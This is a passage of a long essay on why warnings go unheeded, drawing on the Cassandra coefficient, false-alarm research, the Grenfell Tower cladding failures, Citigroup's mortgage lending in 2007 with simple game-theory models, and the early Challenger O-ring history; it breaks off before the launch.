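Eddy and Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, tried to help decision-makers choose which warnings to take seriously. Their book *Warnings* (2017) introduced the "Cassandra coefficient," a checklist of 24 factors in four groups. Users rate each factor high, medium, low or absent, as IBM explains in a blog post on the book. Markopolos might score as follows:

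| Group | Some of the factors | Markopolos's case |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | Has it never happened before? Do experts wrongly agree that all is well? Could anyone do something about it? | Low to medium. The SEC could easily have checked, but Ponzi schemes were familiar and many experts already distrusted Madoff. |
| The audience | Is responsibility spread out? Is the subject too complex for them? Do they settle for a partial remedy? | High. Two offices were involved, lawyers had to judge options trading, and they settled for making Madoff register. |
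| The warner | Is he a proven expert? Does he rely on data? Does he question accepted views? Is he off-putting? | High on all of them. |
| The critics | Do they have a stake in the accepted view? Do they lack expertise themselves? | Medium. The examiners had their own earlier work to defend. |

Someone else could easily score Markopolos differently. In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor, a professional investor, rated the warning and the critics low, the audience moderate and the warner high. He concluded that the book's advice would have led him to give warnings about Madoff somewhat low priority.

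The checklist also mixes signs that a warning is right with signs that it will be ignored. An expert who relies on data is more likely to be right. An agency that is confused, or whose responsibilities are split, is more likely to ignore a warning, whether it is right or wrong. A high score may therefore mean that a warning deserves more attention than it will get, or only that it will get little attention.

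The more serious weakness is that Clarke and Eddy derived the template from their past case studies, as The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* describes, and in those cases the warner had turned out to be right. Clarke says in *How Some People Predict Disasters before They Happen* that with the template "we can begin to tell who's right and who's Chicken Little." To know that, they would also have to score many people whose warnings turned out to be wrong.

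Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people who warn of a disaster are right, and that nine of those 10 are abrasive, data-driven experts. If three in ten of the 990 who are wrong also fit that description, then 306 people fit it, and only nine of them are right. Fitting the profile therefore raises a warner's chance of being right from 1% to about 3%, which could justify a phone call but not much more. If nine in ten of the mistaken warners fit it, the chance stays at 1% and the profile is worthless. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. *Warnings* discusses some failed predictions, but only briefly.

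Another of Clarke's tests seems more useful. According to MIT News, he has observed that real Cassandras show their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong. Markopolos did this in 2000 by having two other specialists check his calculations. Cranks often say that nobody has refuted them, so it matters whether competent people have tried.

### Do false alarms destroy trust?

If the SEC had checked more tips, more of its checks would have found nothing. This would be a serious problem if every false alarm made people less willing to act on the next warning. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from weather forecasting, which has many warnings and a record of which were false.

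About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado would be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. The study did not measure whether people ignored the warnings, and these areas may differ in ways the analysis missed. But a survey of residents in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action.

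Other researchers have found that false alarms have little or no effect on how people respond to later warnings. Dow and Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), studied coastal residents of South Carolina whom officials told to evacuate twice in one summer, for hurricanes that came ashore in North Carolina instead. The first false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time. Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether residents took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Mileti and Sorensen had concluded in 1990 that false alarms need not reduce people's response if people understand why the alarm was false.

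Experiments at the University of Washington help to explain the mixed results. Participants used forecasts to decide each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often the advice to salt was a false alarm. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, and a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing helped more. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions* (2012), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that people who received probabilities trusted the forecast more and were less deterred from acting when forecasting errors increased.

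False alarms probably reduce trust, but not so much that a warner should wait to be certain, and stating the odds limits the loss. It is less clear how far this applies to the SEC, because tornado warnings come from one forecasting service, whose record people can learn, while tips come from thousands of strangers. The false alarm that made Cheung wary of informants came from a short-seller who had nothing to do with Markopolos.

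## Grenfell Tower: a known danger that no one was responsible for

Just before 1 a.m. on June 14, 2017, a fire started in a kitchen in Grenfell Tower, a 24-story public housing block in west London. It reached the outside wall and climbed to the roof, and 72 people died. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in aluminum composite material (ACM) panels, made of two thin sheets of aluminum around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

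By the time Grenfell Tower burned, British officials had known for 26 years that fire could race up the cladding of a tall building. The SEC's lawyers had thought Markopolos was wrong, but here few people denied that some cladding was dangerous. They assumed somebody else was dealing with it. This is diffuse responsibility, in which many bodies are each responsible for part of a risk and none is answerable for the whole. The fullest account is the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), which draws on 312 days of hearings.

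### The warnings, 1991 to 2017

The law in England requires the outside walls of a building to resist the spread of fire. The ministry in charge of building rules publishes guidance on how to comply, known as Approved Document B. Until after the fire, this guidance accepted panels with a fire rating called Class 0 on tall buildings. A panel earns this rating in small laboratory tests, mainly of how flames spread over its surface, so a panel with a core that burns can still be rated Class 0.

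In April 1991, a fire in a refuse area at the foot of Knowsley Heights, an 11-story block near Liverpool, spread up one whole side of the building but killed no one. The government, which had paid for the plastic cladding, asked the Building Research Establishment (BRE), then a state laboratory, to investigate. BRE blamed the lack of fire barriers in the gap behind the panels. It did not mention that the panels could burn, apparently because its investigators took a Class 0 rating to mean non-combustible. The ministry tightened its advice on barriers, added a general caution about combustible materials and kept the Class 0 standard. Its press office asked officials to play down the fire.

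Three years later, the BRE scientist Raymond Connolly burned ten cladding systems on a nine-meter rig. Eight used Class 0 plastic sheets, and the flames often ran to the top. Connolly told the ministry that small tests did not adequately measure how a whole wall would behave. But he did not think the matter was urgent, and the ministry changed nothing.

In June 1999, fire climbed nine floors of Garnock Court, a 14-story block in Irvine, Scotland, and one resident died. The local council hired BRE, by then a private company, which found that the panels fell far short of Class 0 and suggested replacing them with non-combustible ones. BRE left both the finding and the suggestion out of the version of its report that it sent to the ministry. The Inquiry thought that somebody had probably removed the finding deliberately, but could not find out who or why.

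A committee of MPs investigated cladding after that fire. It concluded that most systems in use posed no serious threat, but that the government should not wait for a fire that killed many people before taking all reasonable steps. It recommended that all cladding should be non-combustible or pass a full-scale test. In a note to the minister, Nick Raynsford, officials said that none of the recommendations was substantial, and they did not mention non-combustible cladding. The ministry added the full-scale test to its guidance as an alternative to Class 0, so builders could keep using Class 0, which was easier to meet.

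The ministry also paid BRE for more research, which produced the clearest warning. In tests that began in 2001, BRE put ACM panels with polyethylene cores on its full-scale rig. The wall failed within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 meters high, twice the height of the rig, and staff put the fire out less than a minute later. The same product had met Class 0 in the small tests. Seven of the other ten products BRE tested had not, although their makers sold them as Class 0. BRE's report to the ministry in September 2002 said only that these matters might need "further consideration." The ministry did not alert the industry or change the guidance, and nobody published the results until after the Inquiry had begun.

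In July 2009, a fire at Lakanal House in south London spread down the building as well as up and killed six people. Eleven days later Brian Martin, the ministry's specialist on the fire guidance, wrote that he saw no need to change it. Two weeks after that, he ended BRE's investigation for the ministry. In December, the head of the London Fire Brigade asked the ministry to advise landlords across the country to check their panels. The ministry reminded landlords of the guidance and suggested that they consult their local building inspectors if in doubt.

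The coroner at the Lakanal inquest wrote to Eric Pickles, the secretary of state, on March 28, 2013. In *Lakanal House fire 3 July 2009*, she called Approved Document B "a most difficult document to use" and recommended a review to make it clear, particularly on how fire spreads over the outside of a building (Kirkham, 2013). She did not ask for a ban on combustible cladding. Pickles (2013) replied within the legal limit of 56 days and promised a new edition in 2016/17. According to Inside Housing's *Former minister admits scepticism over Lakanal recommendations*, he told the Inquiry that changing the rules had not seemed "immediately urgent."

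Stephen Williams, the junior minister who was supposed to carry out the coroner's recommendations, never saw her letter. FIA's *Minister responsible for implementing Lakanal fire recommendations never read them* reports that he considered it "concluded business" because Pickles had answered it. Officials had told him that she wanted action on window installers, though she had not mentioned them.

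A cross-party fire safety group of MPs and peers also wrote to successive ministers between the inquest and the fire. Williams told the group in 2014 that he had seen nothing to suggest that the changes it wanted were urgent. The group warned him that if people died in a fire before the review, it would make the correspondence known. It mainly demanded sprinklers and a start to the promised review, so its letters were a weaker warning about cladding than the 2001 test. The new edition had not appeared when Grenfell Tower burned.

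Some of this inaction was defensible at the time. In 2000, the two cladding fires that the ministry knew best had killed one person between them, and the MPs' committee had been fairly reassuring. Inaction after the 2001 test is much harder to excuse, because the test was specific, its results reached the officials who wrote the guidance, and the precaution was cheap. The ministry could have stopped recommending Class 0 for new work without stripping any existing buildings. It had the chance in 2002, when it added European fire ratings to the guidance, but it chose a rating that most Class 0 products could meet. The Inquiry describes this choice as a compromise between fire safety and avoiding distortion of the market. In 2024, the National Audit Office reported that making England's existing buildings safe would cost between £12.6 billion and £22.4 billion.

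### How each check relied on another

BRE's Sarah Colwell, who ran the tests, was shocked by how fast the ACM wall burned. She and her colleague Deborah Smith thought it was clear that such panels should not be used on tall buildings, but they thought it was the ministry's job to decide what to do. Anthony Burd, the official who received their report, thought it was BRE's job to explain what the results meant. Colwell could not remember the ministry reacting when BRE presented some of the most worrying results, and Burd could not remember BRE expressing any shock, so each could take the other's calm as a sign that nothing was badly wrong.

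Burd also believed that ACM panels were already illegal on tall buildings because they breached the general requirement to resist fire. That left builders to notice that a product might meet the official guidance and still break the law, but most builders treated the guidance as the law.

The same thing happened during the refurbishment. Exova, the fire engineers, wrote that the work would not make fire more likely to spread over the outside of the building, and that a later version of their report would confirm this. They never produced that version. The architects, Studio E, relied on Exova and on the cladding specialists, Harley. Harley thought that others, and ultimately the council's building inspectors, would make sure the design was safe. Rydon, the main contractor, left fire safety to its subcontractors and the architects. The landlord, a tenant management organization, relied on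 the professionals it had hired. An overworked council inspector then approved the project without a complete fire strategy. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that everyone who helped to choose the materials thought somebody else was responsible for their safety.

None of these bodies had the job of finding out whether the whole wall would burn, or a budget to do it. When Martin ended BRE's work at Lakanal House, he wrote that someone else would have to fund any further visits. He told the Inquiry that he had worried about spending too much of the ministry's money on one fire. The police and the fire brigade were still investigating, but only to establish whether Lakanal House had complied with the rules. The ministry was responsible for judging whether the rules were good enough, and it had just stopped funding work that could have helped it decide.

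### What bystander experiments can explain

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley studied a similar problem in individuals in an experiment published in 1968. Male students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke came through a wall vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes. When each student sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and carried on writing, only 10% did. The researchers also tested eight groups of three real subjects. If these subjects had been as likely to report the smoke as students who were alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups, but someone did in only 38%. Many of those who didn't report it had decided, because the others seemed calm, that it was steam or vapor from the air conditioning.

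A companion study, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), tested what happens when people cannot see each other. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom and heard what sounded like another participant having a seizure. The voice was a recording. Among students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the voice cut off, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four were.

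By the end of the seizure, five bystanders would have been no more likely than one to get the victim help, even though only one of them had to act. Darley and Latané give the formula: if each of *n* people acts with probability *P*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With two bystanders, each acting 62% of the time, that is 1 − 0.38², or 86%. With five, each acting 31% of the time, it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. If the checks on a building work in the same way, adding another inspector may not make it any more likely that someone acts on a danger.

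But the students were strangers with no duty to act and only minutes to decide. The people who dealt with cladding had years, could write to each other, and in many cases had contracts or legal duties that required them to check. Institutions ought therefore to do better than the students, though they also have reasons for inaction that the students lacked, such as budgets and fear of offending an industry. At Grenfell people relied heavily on others' expertise, but in the seizure study all five subjects who thought the other listener was a medical student with emergency room experience still went for help. Five subjects are too few to prove much. The experiments make it believable that decent, worried people can wait for each other, but the evidence that this happened over cladding comes from the Inquiry's documents and witnesses.

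### Dishonest or merely uncoordinated?

Calling responsibility for the fire diffuse can sound like an excuse for the manufacturers. Many of the bereaved and survivors blame them for selling products they knew were dangerous, and the Inquiry largely agreed, finding "systematic dishonesty" among them. Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed since 2005 how dangerous they were when folded into the box shape used at Grenfell. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, misled buyers about a fire test that it had passed with the help of fire-resistant boards. Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, knowingly made the false claim that one successful test of a particular wall showed its product was suitable for any tall building. Arconic denies that it misled anyone or sold an unsafe product.

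The Inquiry judged the designers and builders incompetent rather than dishonest. It found no evidence that the ministry had deliberately hidden the results of the 2001 test. More likely, officials had shelved the results and forgotten them. Smith and Martin attended a meeting in June 2017 to advise the government on Grenfell's cladding, and neither mentioned the test.

The government's drive to cut regulation after 2010 also played a part. The Inquiry found that it so dominated the ministry's thinking that officials ignored or delayed even matters of life and death. Pickles said the policy did not cover the building regulations, but the Inquiry rejected his evidence because his officials and the documents contradicted it. The policy helps explain the slow response to the coroner, though not the failures of the 1990s or 2002.

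Dishonesty and diffuse responsibility made each other worse. A misleading brochure is most useful to a seller when every buyer assumes somebody else has checked it. But honest manufacturers would not have been enough to prevent the disaster. The panel that BRE burned in 2001 did meet Class 0, so a company could have described it truthfully and still sold it for use on towers. The ministry had paid for that test, so it had proof of the danger without hearing it from Arconic.

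### One regulator

The Inquiry found that responsibility for building safety was scattered across several ministries and public bodies, and recommended a single regulator answering to a single minister. A 2022 law had already given England a partial version, the Building Safety Regulator, which since October 2023 has had to approve the design of tall residential buildings before work starts. Previously, developers could choose their own inspectors.

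In its formal response, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), the UK government apologized to the bereaved and survivors and accepted the idea of a single regulator, but wanted to keep product testing and certification separate. In January 2026, the Building Safety Regulator left the workplace safety agency and became a separate body. The government plans to build it into the single regulator, which still needed new legislation at that point.

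Concentrating responsibility can slow approvals. Developers have complained that the new regulator takes many months to decide on designs, when it is supposed to take 12 weeks. People would blame the regulator much more for an unsafe tower than for homes that never get built, so it has a reason to be slow.

Having a single owner does not guarantee action either. The ministry was always responsible for Approved Document B, but for years the work depended heavily on Martin, who told the Inquiry he had become a "single point of failure." Inside Housing's *Complacent government well aware of cladding risks before Grenfell fire* quotes the Inquiry's finding that senior officials' management of his team was "sporadic" or "non-existent." A single body, whether for buildings or for AI, therefore needs enough staff and money to investigate, the power to act on what it finds, and someone outside it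 who will notice if it does nothing. The coroner could only demand a reply, which she received on time. The Inquiry also recommended that the government keep a public record of what coroners, parliamentary committees and inquiries ask it to do, with what it has done about each request or why it has refused.

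## Citigroup in 2007: why firms carry on when they can see the danger

On July 9, 2007, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, then the largest bank in the United States. "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance," he said, adding that Citigroup was still dancing. Four months later, he resigned as the bank announced losses of $8 billion to $11 billion on mortgage investments. People often quote the remark as proof that bankers saw the mortgage crash coming and carried on anyway.

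Prince was talking about a different business, lending to private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money. The big banks were competing to make these loans. Time noted that he expected the lending boom to end at some point. But he thought there was too much money around for trouble in subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) to disrupt it.

In March 2010, Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that private equity firms had pushed the banks into lending on terms that were bad for the banks, and that no big bank could stop on its own (*Interview of Charles O. Prince*, 2010). He said that if he had phoned his rivals and proposed that they all stop, lawyers would have told him he was going to jail. He also said that mortgages had not been on his "radar screen at all." At a public hearing the next month, he said that a bank that refused to take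 part could not expect "to have any people left" (Naked Capitalism, 2010).

Competitive pressure keeps a firm going even when it sees the danger, because it would lose its place in the market if it stopped alone. AI companies now make a similar argument about slowing down.

Prince also told the commission that, at a dinner at the New York Federal Reserve, he had suggested that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and the regulators direct all the banks to tighten their lending. Naked Capitalism wanted evidence of this, and Paulson's memoir provides some. It describes the question and dates the dinner to June 26, 2007. By then it was probably too late. Two weeks after the interview appeared, according to Naked Capitalism (2007), banks gave up trying to sell about $20 billion of debt from the Chrysler and Alliance Boots buyouts and had to keep the loans.

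In October, Citigroup expected to write off $1.4 billion on buyout loans and $1.3 billion on subprime securities (Calculated Risk, 2007). The subprime losses eventually reached about $50 billion, on securities the bank had believed were almost risk-free, according to RealClearMarkets' *Commissioners Blast 2 Former Top Executives at Citigroup* (2010). The danger Prince knowingly accepted was therefore much smaller than the one he says he missed.

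### Richard Bowen's warnings

Richard Bowen did see a danger in Citigroup's mortgages. He was responsible for checking the quality of the home loans that the bank bought from other lenders, which came to more than $90 billion a year. About $50 billion of these were prime mortgages, for borrowers with good credit, and the bank sold most of them on with a promise that they met its standards. Monthly reports showed that 95% of them met those standards.

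Bowen told the commission that in mid-2006 he discovered that the 95% of files counted as passing included those that would pass only if their missing documents turned up (Bowen, 2010, *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III*). Only 40% of the files were in order. Another 55% lacked required documents, such as proof of income, and 5% broke the bank's rules, so 60% were defective. The defective share rose above 80% in 2007.

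Many managers told Bowen that a missing document was only a "technical exception" and that these borrowers would repay as reliably as anyone else. He suspected that lenders were leaving out documents that would have disqualified the loan. Nobody could settle the question, because the bank had no system for comparing the results of its checks with repayments. Bowen asked for one in June 2006 and got it in November 2007. It showed that 5.7% of borrowers with complete files were at least 30 days behind on payments, compared with 9.4% of those with missing documents and 13.4% of those whose files broke the rules.

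Standards for subprime loans were slipping too, under clear pressure from competitors. Citigroup's policy was to buy a pool of subprime loans only if its underwriters, the staff who judge whether a loan is sound, approved at least 90% of a sample. Bowen described pools the bank bought with approval rates of 70% and 72%. In another pool, a risk officer changed 260 of the underwriters' 716 refusals to approvals. Lenders had complained that Citigroup was fussier than its rivals, and managers often told the underwriters to apply the lender's standards instead of the bank's. Bowen also told the commission about loans for which borrowers stated their income without proving it. According to New Economic Perspectives' *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (2015), he said the bank had decided to "hold our nose" and buy them "if we want to stay in business."

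On November 3, 2007, as newspapers speculated that Prince would resign, Bowen emailed four of the most senior people at Citigroup: Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who chaired the board's executive committee; David Bushnell, the senior risk officer; Gary Crittenden, the chief financial officer; and Bonnie Howard, the chief auditor. American Banker's *Citigroup Executive Warned of Subprime Risks* reported that Bowen warned of "breakdowns of internal controls" and losses that the bank might not have recognized. He asked for an investigation by people outside his division.

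A company lawyer phoned three days later to say that the bank was taking the email seriously and would be in touch. Nobody called again until January. In February 2008, Citigroup gave the last of Bowen's underwriting duties to other managers, put him in charge of "Special Projects," and a week later placed him on paid leave. He left in January 2009. His manager, Owen Davis, who had given the same warnings, had lost his own responsibilities by early 2007 and retired. In the 1980s, colleagues at an Oklahoma bank had nicknamed Bowen "Chicken Little" for trying to restrain its lending. That bank fired him in 1984 and failed two years later.

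This is Bowen's own account, though he gave the Securities and Exchange Commission more than 1,000 pages of documents to support it. The email came too late to help, since Prince resigned the next day. The 2006 warnings might have made a difference, but even they concerned a smaller loss than the one that nearly sank the bank. Citigroup sold most of the prime loans that Bowen was worried about, so its main risk was that buyers would make it take them back. Its 2009 accounts include a charge of $493 million for such claims by government-backed buyers, about 1% of what it lost on subprime securities. Bowen had shown that many loans were bad, which is different from predicting that house prices would fall nationwide.

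### Two banks and a trap

An invented example with two banks shows how each can see a danger and still carry on. If both lend on careful terms, each earns $2 billion a year. If both lend on loose terms, they do more business and each earns $3 billion. If only one is loose, it takes the other's clients and earns $5 billion, while the careful bank earns nothing. But a bank that lends loosely also runs a 25% chance each year of losing $8 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion. After subtracting that loss, the banks can expect to earn:

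| | Bank B is careful | Bank B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A is careful** | A: $2 billion, B: $2 billion | A: $0, B: $3 billion |
| **Bank A is loose** | A: $3 billion, B: $0 | A: $1 billion, B: $1 billion |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 billion more by lending loosely. The same is true of B, so both lend loosely and earn $1 billion each, although each would earn $2 billion if both were careful. Each chief executive can know every number in the table and still make the same choice. Prince's "impossible" is a little strong, since a bank can always stop alone if its owners will accept the cost, though its chief executive might soon lose his job.

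Competition also raises how likely a crash must be before a bank should act on a warning. Being loose brings in an extra $3 billion whatever the other bank does, so a bank acting alone should stop only if its expected loss exceeds $3 billion, which means the chance of a crash is above 37.5%. If the two banks could decide together, each would give up only $1 billion by being careful, so they should stop at 12.5%. When the chance is between those figures, both banks can fully believe a warning and still carry on.

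### Why nobody wants to leave first

The banks in the table would welcome a rule that made them both careful, but investors who are making money from a bubble, when prices are well above what the assets are worth, might not. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, built a mathematical model of such investors. In the model, a price rises quickly for good reasons and then rises above the asset's real value at a moment nobody can identify. Professional traders discover this one after another, and none knows whether she is among the first or the last. The bubble bursts when enough of them have sold, and no trader is rich enough to burst it alone.

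A trader who sells immediately misses the remaining gains, but she loses them all if she waits until after the crash. She therefore weighs the extra growth from staying against the loss from a crash. Suppose the price is rising 1.5% a month faster than a safe investment, and a crash would wipe out 30% of it. It pays her to stay as long as the chance of a crash in the coming month is below 5% (1.5 ÷ 30). The potential loss increases as the bubble grows, and once a crash would wipe out 50%, she should sell when the monthly chance reaches 3%.

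Each trader therefore waits for some time after she learns of the bubble, so it can keep growing after every professional knows about it, even though together they could end it. The bubble grows larger the more their views on timing differ. They don't want to coordinate, because their profits come from less informed buyers.

Firms can also suffer by staying out of an overpriced market. Abreu and Brunnermeier describe two fund managers who both thought technology stocks were overpriced in the late 1990s. Julian Robertson refused to buy them, and his Tiger fund closed because its returns could not keep up. Stanley Druckenmiller bought them but misjudged when the market would turn. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. He lost heavily and resigned from the Quantum Fund.

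The model also implies that a public warning that fails to burst a bubble can strengthen it for a while. News that many traders see at the same moment can burst a bubble, even if it contains no information about the asset's value, because it gives them an occasion to sell together. But if too few sell, the others learn that the crash is not yet due, and those who sold buy back in.

Managers also have careers to protect. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that a manager who cares about his reputation may copy others and ignore his own information, even though this is bad for society. Their argument depends on how employers judge mistakes. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, summarizes the key assumption that able managers all see part of the same truth while poor ones see unrelated noise. When able managers are wrong, they therefore tend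 to be wrong together.

Suppose half of all managers are able. The able ones all see the same clue, which is right 70% of the time, and the rest do no better than a coin toss. An employer watches two managers and assumes each acts on their own clue. If both are wrong, the chance that any given one is able rises slightly, from 50% to 53%. If only one is wrong, the chance that that manager is able falls to 20%. A manager who privately doubts the crowd therefore has good reason to keep quiet. *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) later showed that managers in this model would almost always have a reason to herd even if the able ones did not see the same clues.

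At the 2010 hearing, commissioner Bill Thomas put the point to Prince less politely, saying that Prince wasn't going to be "the lemming that stopped."

### Did the insiders know?

Both models show that carrying on can be rational for people who see the danger, but not whether people on Wall Street did see it. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) checked this by looking at what people who handled mortgage securities did with their own homes. Someone who sells bad mortgages for a bonus may hide his doubts at work, but he has every reason to act on them when he buys a house with his own money.

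They took mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006 and traced their home purchases and sales in public records. They compared them with stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders, many of whom worked at similar firms and received similar bonuses, and with lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. If the mortgage specialists had known what was coming, some should have sold before prices fell in 2007–2009, or at least avoided buying more property in 2004–2006.

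They did neither. They bought more second homes and moved into more expensive houses during the boom, and their property did significantly worse than that of the other two groups. The difference was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. Staff at firms whose shares later did badly made especially poor investments themselves.

This is good evidence against the idea that Wall Street as a whole knew, although it has gaps. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether anyone had also bet against housing in the stock market, and they did not study chief executives. A manager might also have been confident about his own neighborhood while doubting subprime borrowers elsewhere. But Citigroup's behavior fits their result, since a bank that expected its subprime securities to collapse would have tried to sell them. Prince said that the first half of 2007 was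 the best six months in the company's 200-year history, and that he first became really alarmed in October, when the rating agencies sharply downgraded mortgage securities.

Competitive pressure therefore explains some of the mortgage disaster, but less than Prince's remark suggests. It accounts well for the buyout loans, which he knew were on bad terms. It also helps explain why Citigroup lowered its standards and bought mortgages that its own underwriters had rejected. The belief that house prices would keep rising made those mortgages look harmless, because a borrower who could not pay could sell the house and repay the loan. In the two-bank example, bankers who put the chance of a crash at 5% instead of 25% would expect to earn $2.6 billion each by lending loosely, compared with $2 billion by being careful, so they would not think competition had trapped them.

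Competition may also have strengthened the belief. A bank that is gaining market share has little reason to question its assumptions, and Citigroup's mortgage business rose from thirteenth in the industry in 2001 to third by late 2006. The business also took responsibilities away from Davis and Bowen, the two managers who kept objecting.

### Ways out

When firms see the danger, a rule that binds all of them removes the penalty for stopping first. Prince said he wanted such a rule from Paulson. In the OCC's *Comptroller Dugan Testifies Before the FCIC* (2010), John Dugan, who supervised national banks, argued for one in mortgages, with minimum lending standards for every lender, whether or not it was a bank. A rule for banks alone would have shifted business to the lightly regulated mortgage companies, more than 1,600 of which sold prime loans to Citigroup.

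Firms could also agree to stop, if the law allowed it and they could check compliance. Suppose the two banks promise to lend carefully, and each will return to loose lending for good if it catches the other cheating. If both keep the promise, each earns $10 billion over five years. A bank that cheats and is caught after a year earns $3 billion in that year and $1 billion in each of the next four, or $7 billion in total. If cheating takes three years to detect, the cheat earns $11 billion, so the agreement is unlikely to hold unless inspections catch cheating quickly.

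The remaining option is to change the payoffs. A penalty of slightly more than $1 billion a year for loose lending would make each bank prefer to lend carefully whatever the other did. Bailouts have the opposite effect. If the banks expected taxpayers to cover half of any crash, loose lending by both would be worth $2 billion to each, the same as careful lending, so they would have no reason to seek an agreement. The government later put $45 billion into Citigroup.

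None of this helps much if regulators are as optimistic as the banks, because they will not write rules to prevent a crash they do not expect. But regulators can justify some rules without predicting a crash. Dugan wanted lenders to verify borrowers' incomes, which is sensible whether house prices rise or fall. Missing proof of income was one of the defects Bowen had reported in 2006.

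## Challenger and Columbia: how organizations get used to danger and silence warnings

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised NASA against launching in the cold.

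NASA and Thiokol had known for four years that hot gas was damaging the seals in these joints. The shuttle's managers called the damage an "acceptable risk," much as Citigroup's managers dismissed missing documents as a "technical exception." In a 1996 book about the launch, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a safety standard because nothing bad has happened yet.

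### Seals that were never meant to burn

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two thin rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from them. The second ring was a backup for the first. NASA required such systems to be fail-safe, meaning that a mission could still end safely if one part failed.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces what happened to that standard. In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable." In January 1978, he drafted a memo warning of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure." The Commission found no reply to it, or to a second memo a year later.

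In December 1982, Marshall's managers finally accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened. This meant that the failure of a single ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA waived the requirement that the joint be fail-safe in March 1983, a week before the next flight. Michael Weeks, who approved the waiver, recalled that the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program." Managers still assumed that the second ring would nearly always work.

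Meanwhile, inspectors kept finding damage in the boosters that ships recovered from the sea:

| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring. | They did not discuss it at the review before the next flight. |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded rings in two joints. | They calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test, so they kept flying. |
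| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Soot had passed the first ring in both boosters, and heat had reached a second ring for the first time. | Thiokol called this "not desirable but is acceptable." |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The second had lost 0.032 inches. | Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a "launch constraint," then waived it for six flights in a row. |

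The April 1985 erosion was almost twice the calculated maximum. Mulloy said the calculation applied only to a ring that had sealed, and that this one had been faulty from the start. A leak test before launch had missed the fault because the air pressure was too low to get past the putty, so NASA raised the pressure. But the test air also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas reached the rings through those holes during launch. As NASA raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints in two stages, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Both organizations knew about this side effect and accepted it because the stronger test at least showed that the first ring could seal.

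Some of Thiokol's engineers were alarmed. On July 31, 1985, Roger Boisjoly wrote to the company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that if the same thing happened in one of the joints between segments, the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order." Thiokol set up a task force, but by October Robert Ebeling, one of the managers involved, was so frustrated by delays that he began a report with "HELP!" In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close its file on the problem, although the company had not solved it. Brian Russell, the engineer who had written the internal memo proposing this, told the Commission that he wrote it "because I was asked to do it."

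### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of the launch was about 26°F. On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah told NASA's managers on a conference call why this worried them. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Boisjoly said that sealing the joint with a cold ring would be like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a laboratory test, Thiokol had squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Thiokol was confident in the second ring for only the first 0.17 seconds of a real launch.

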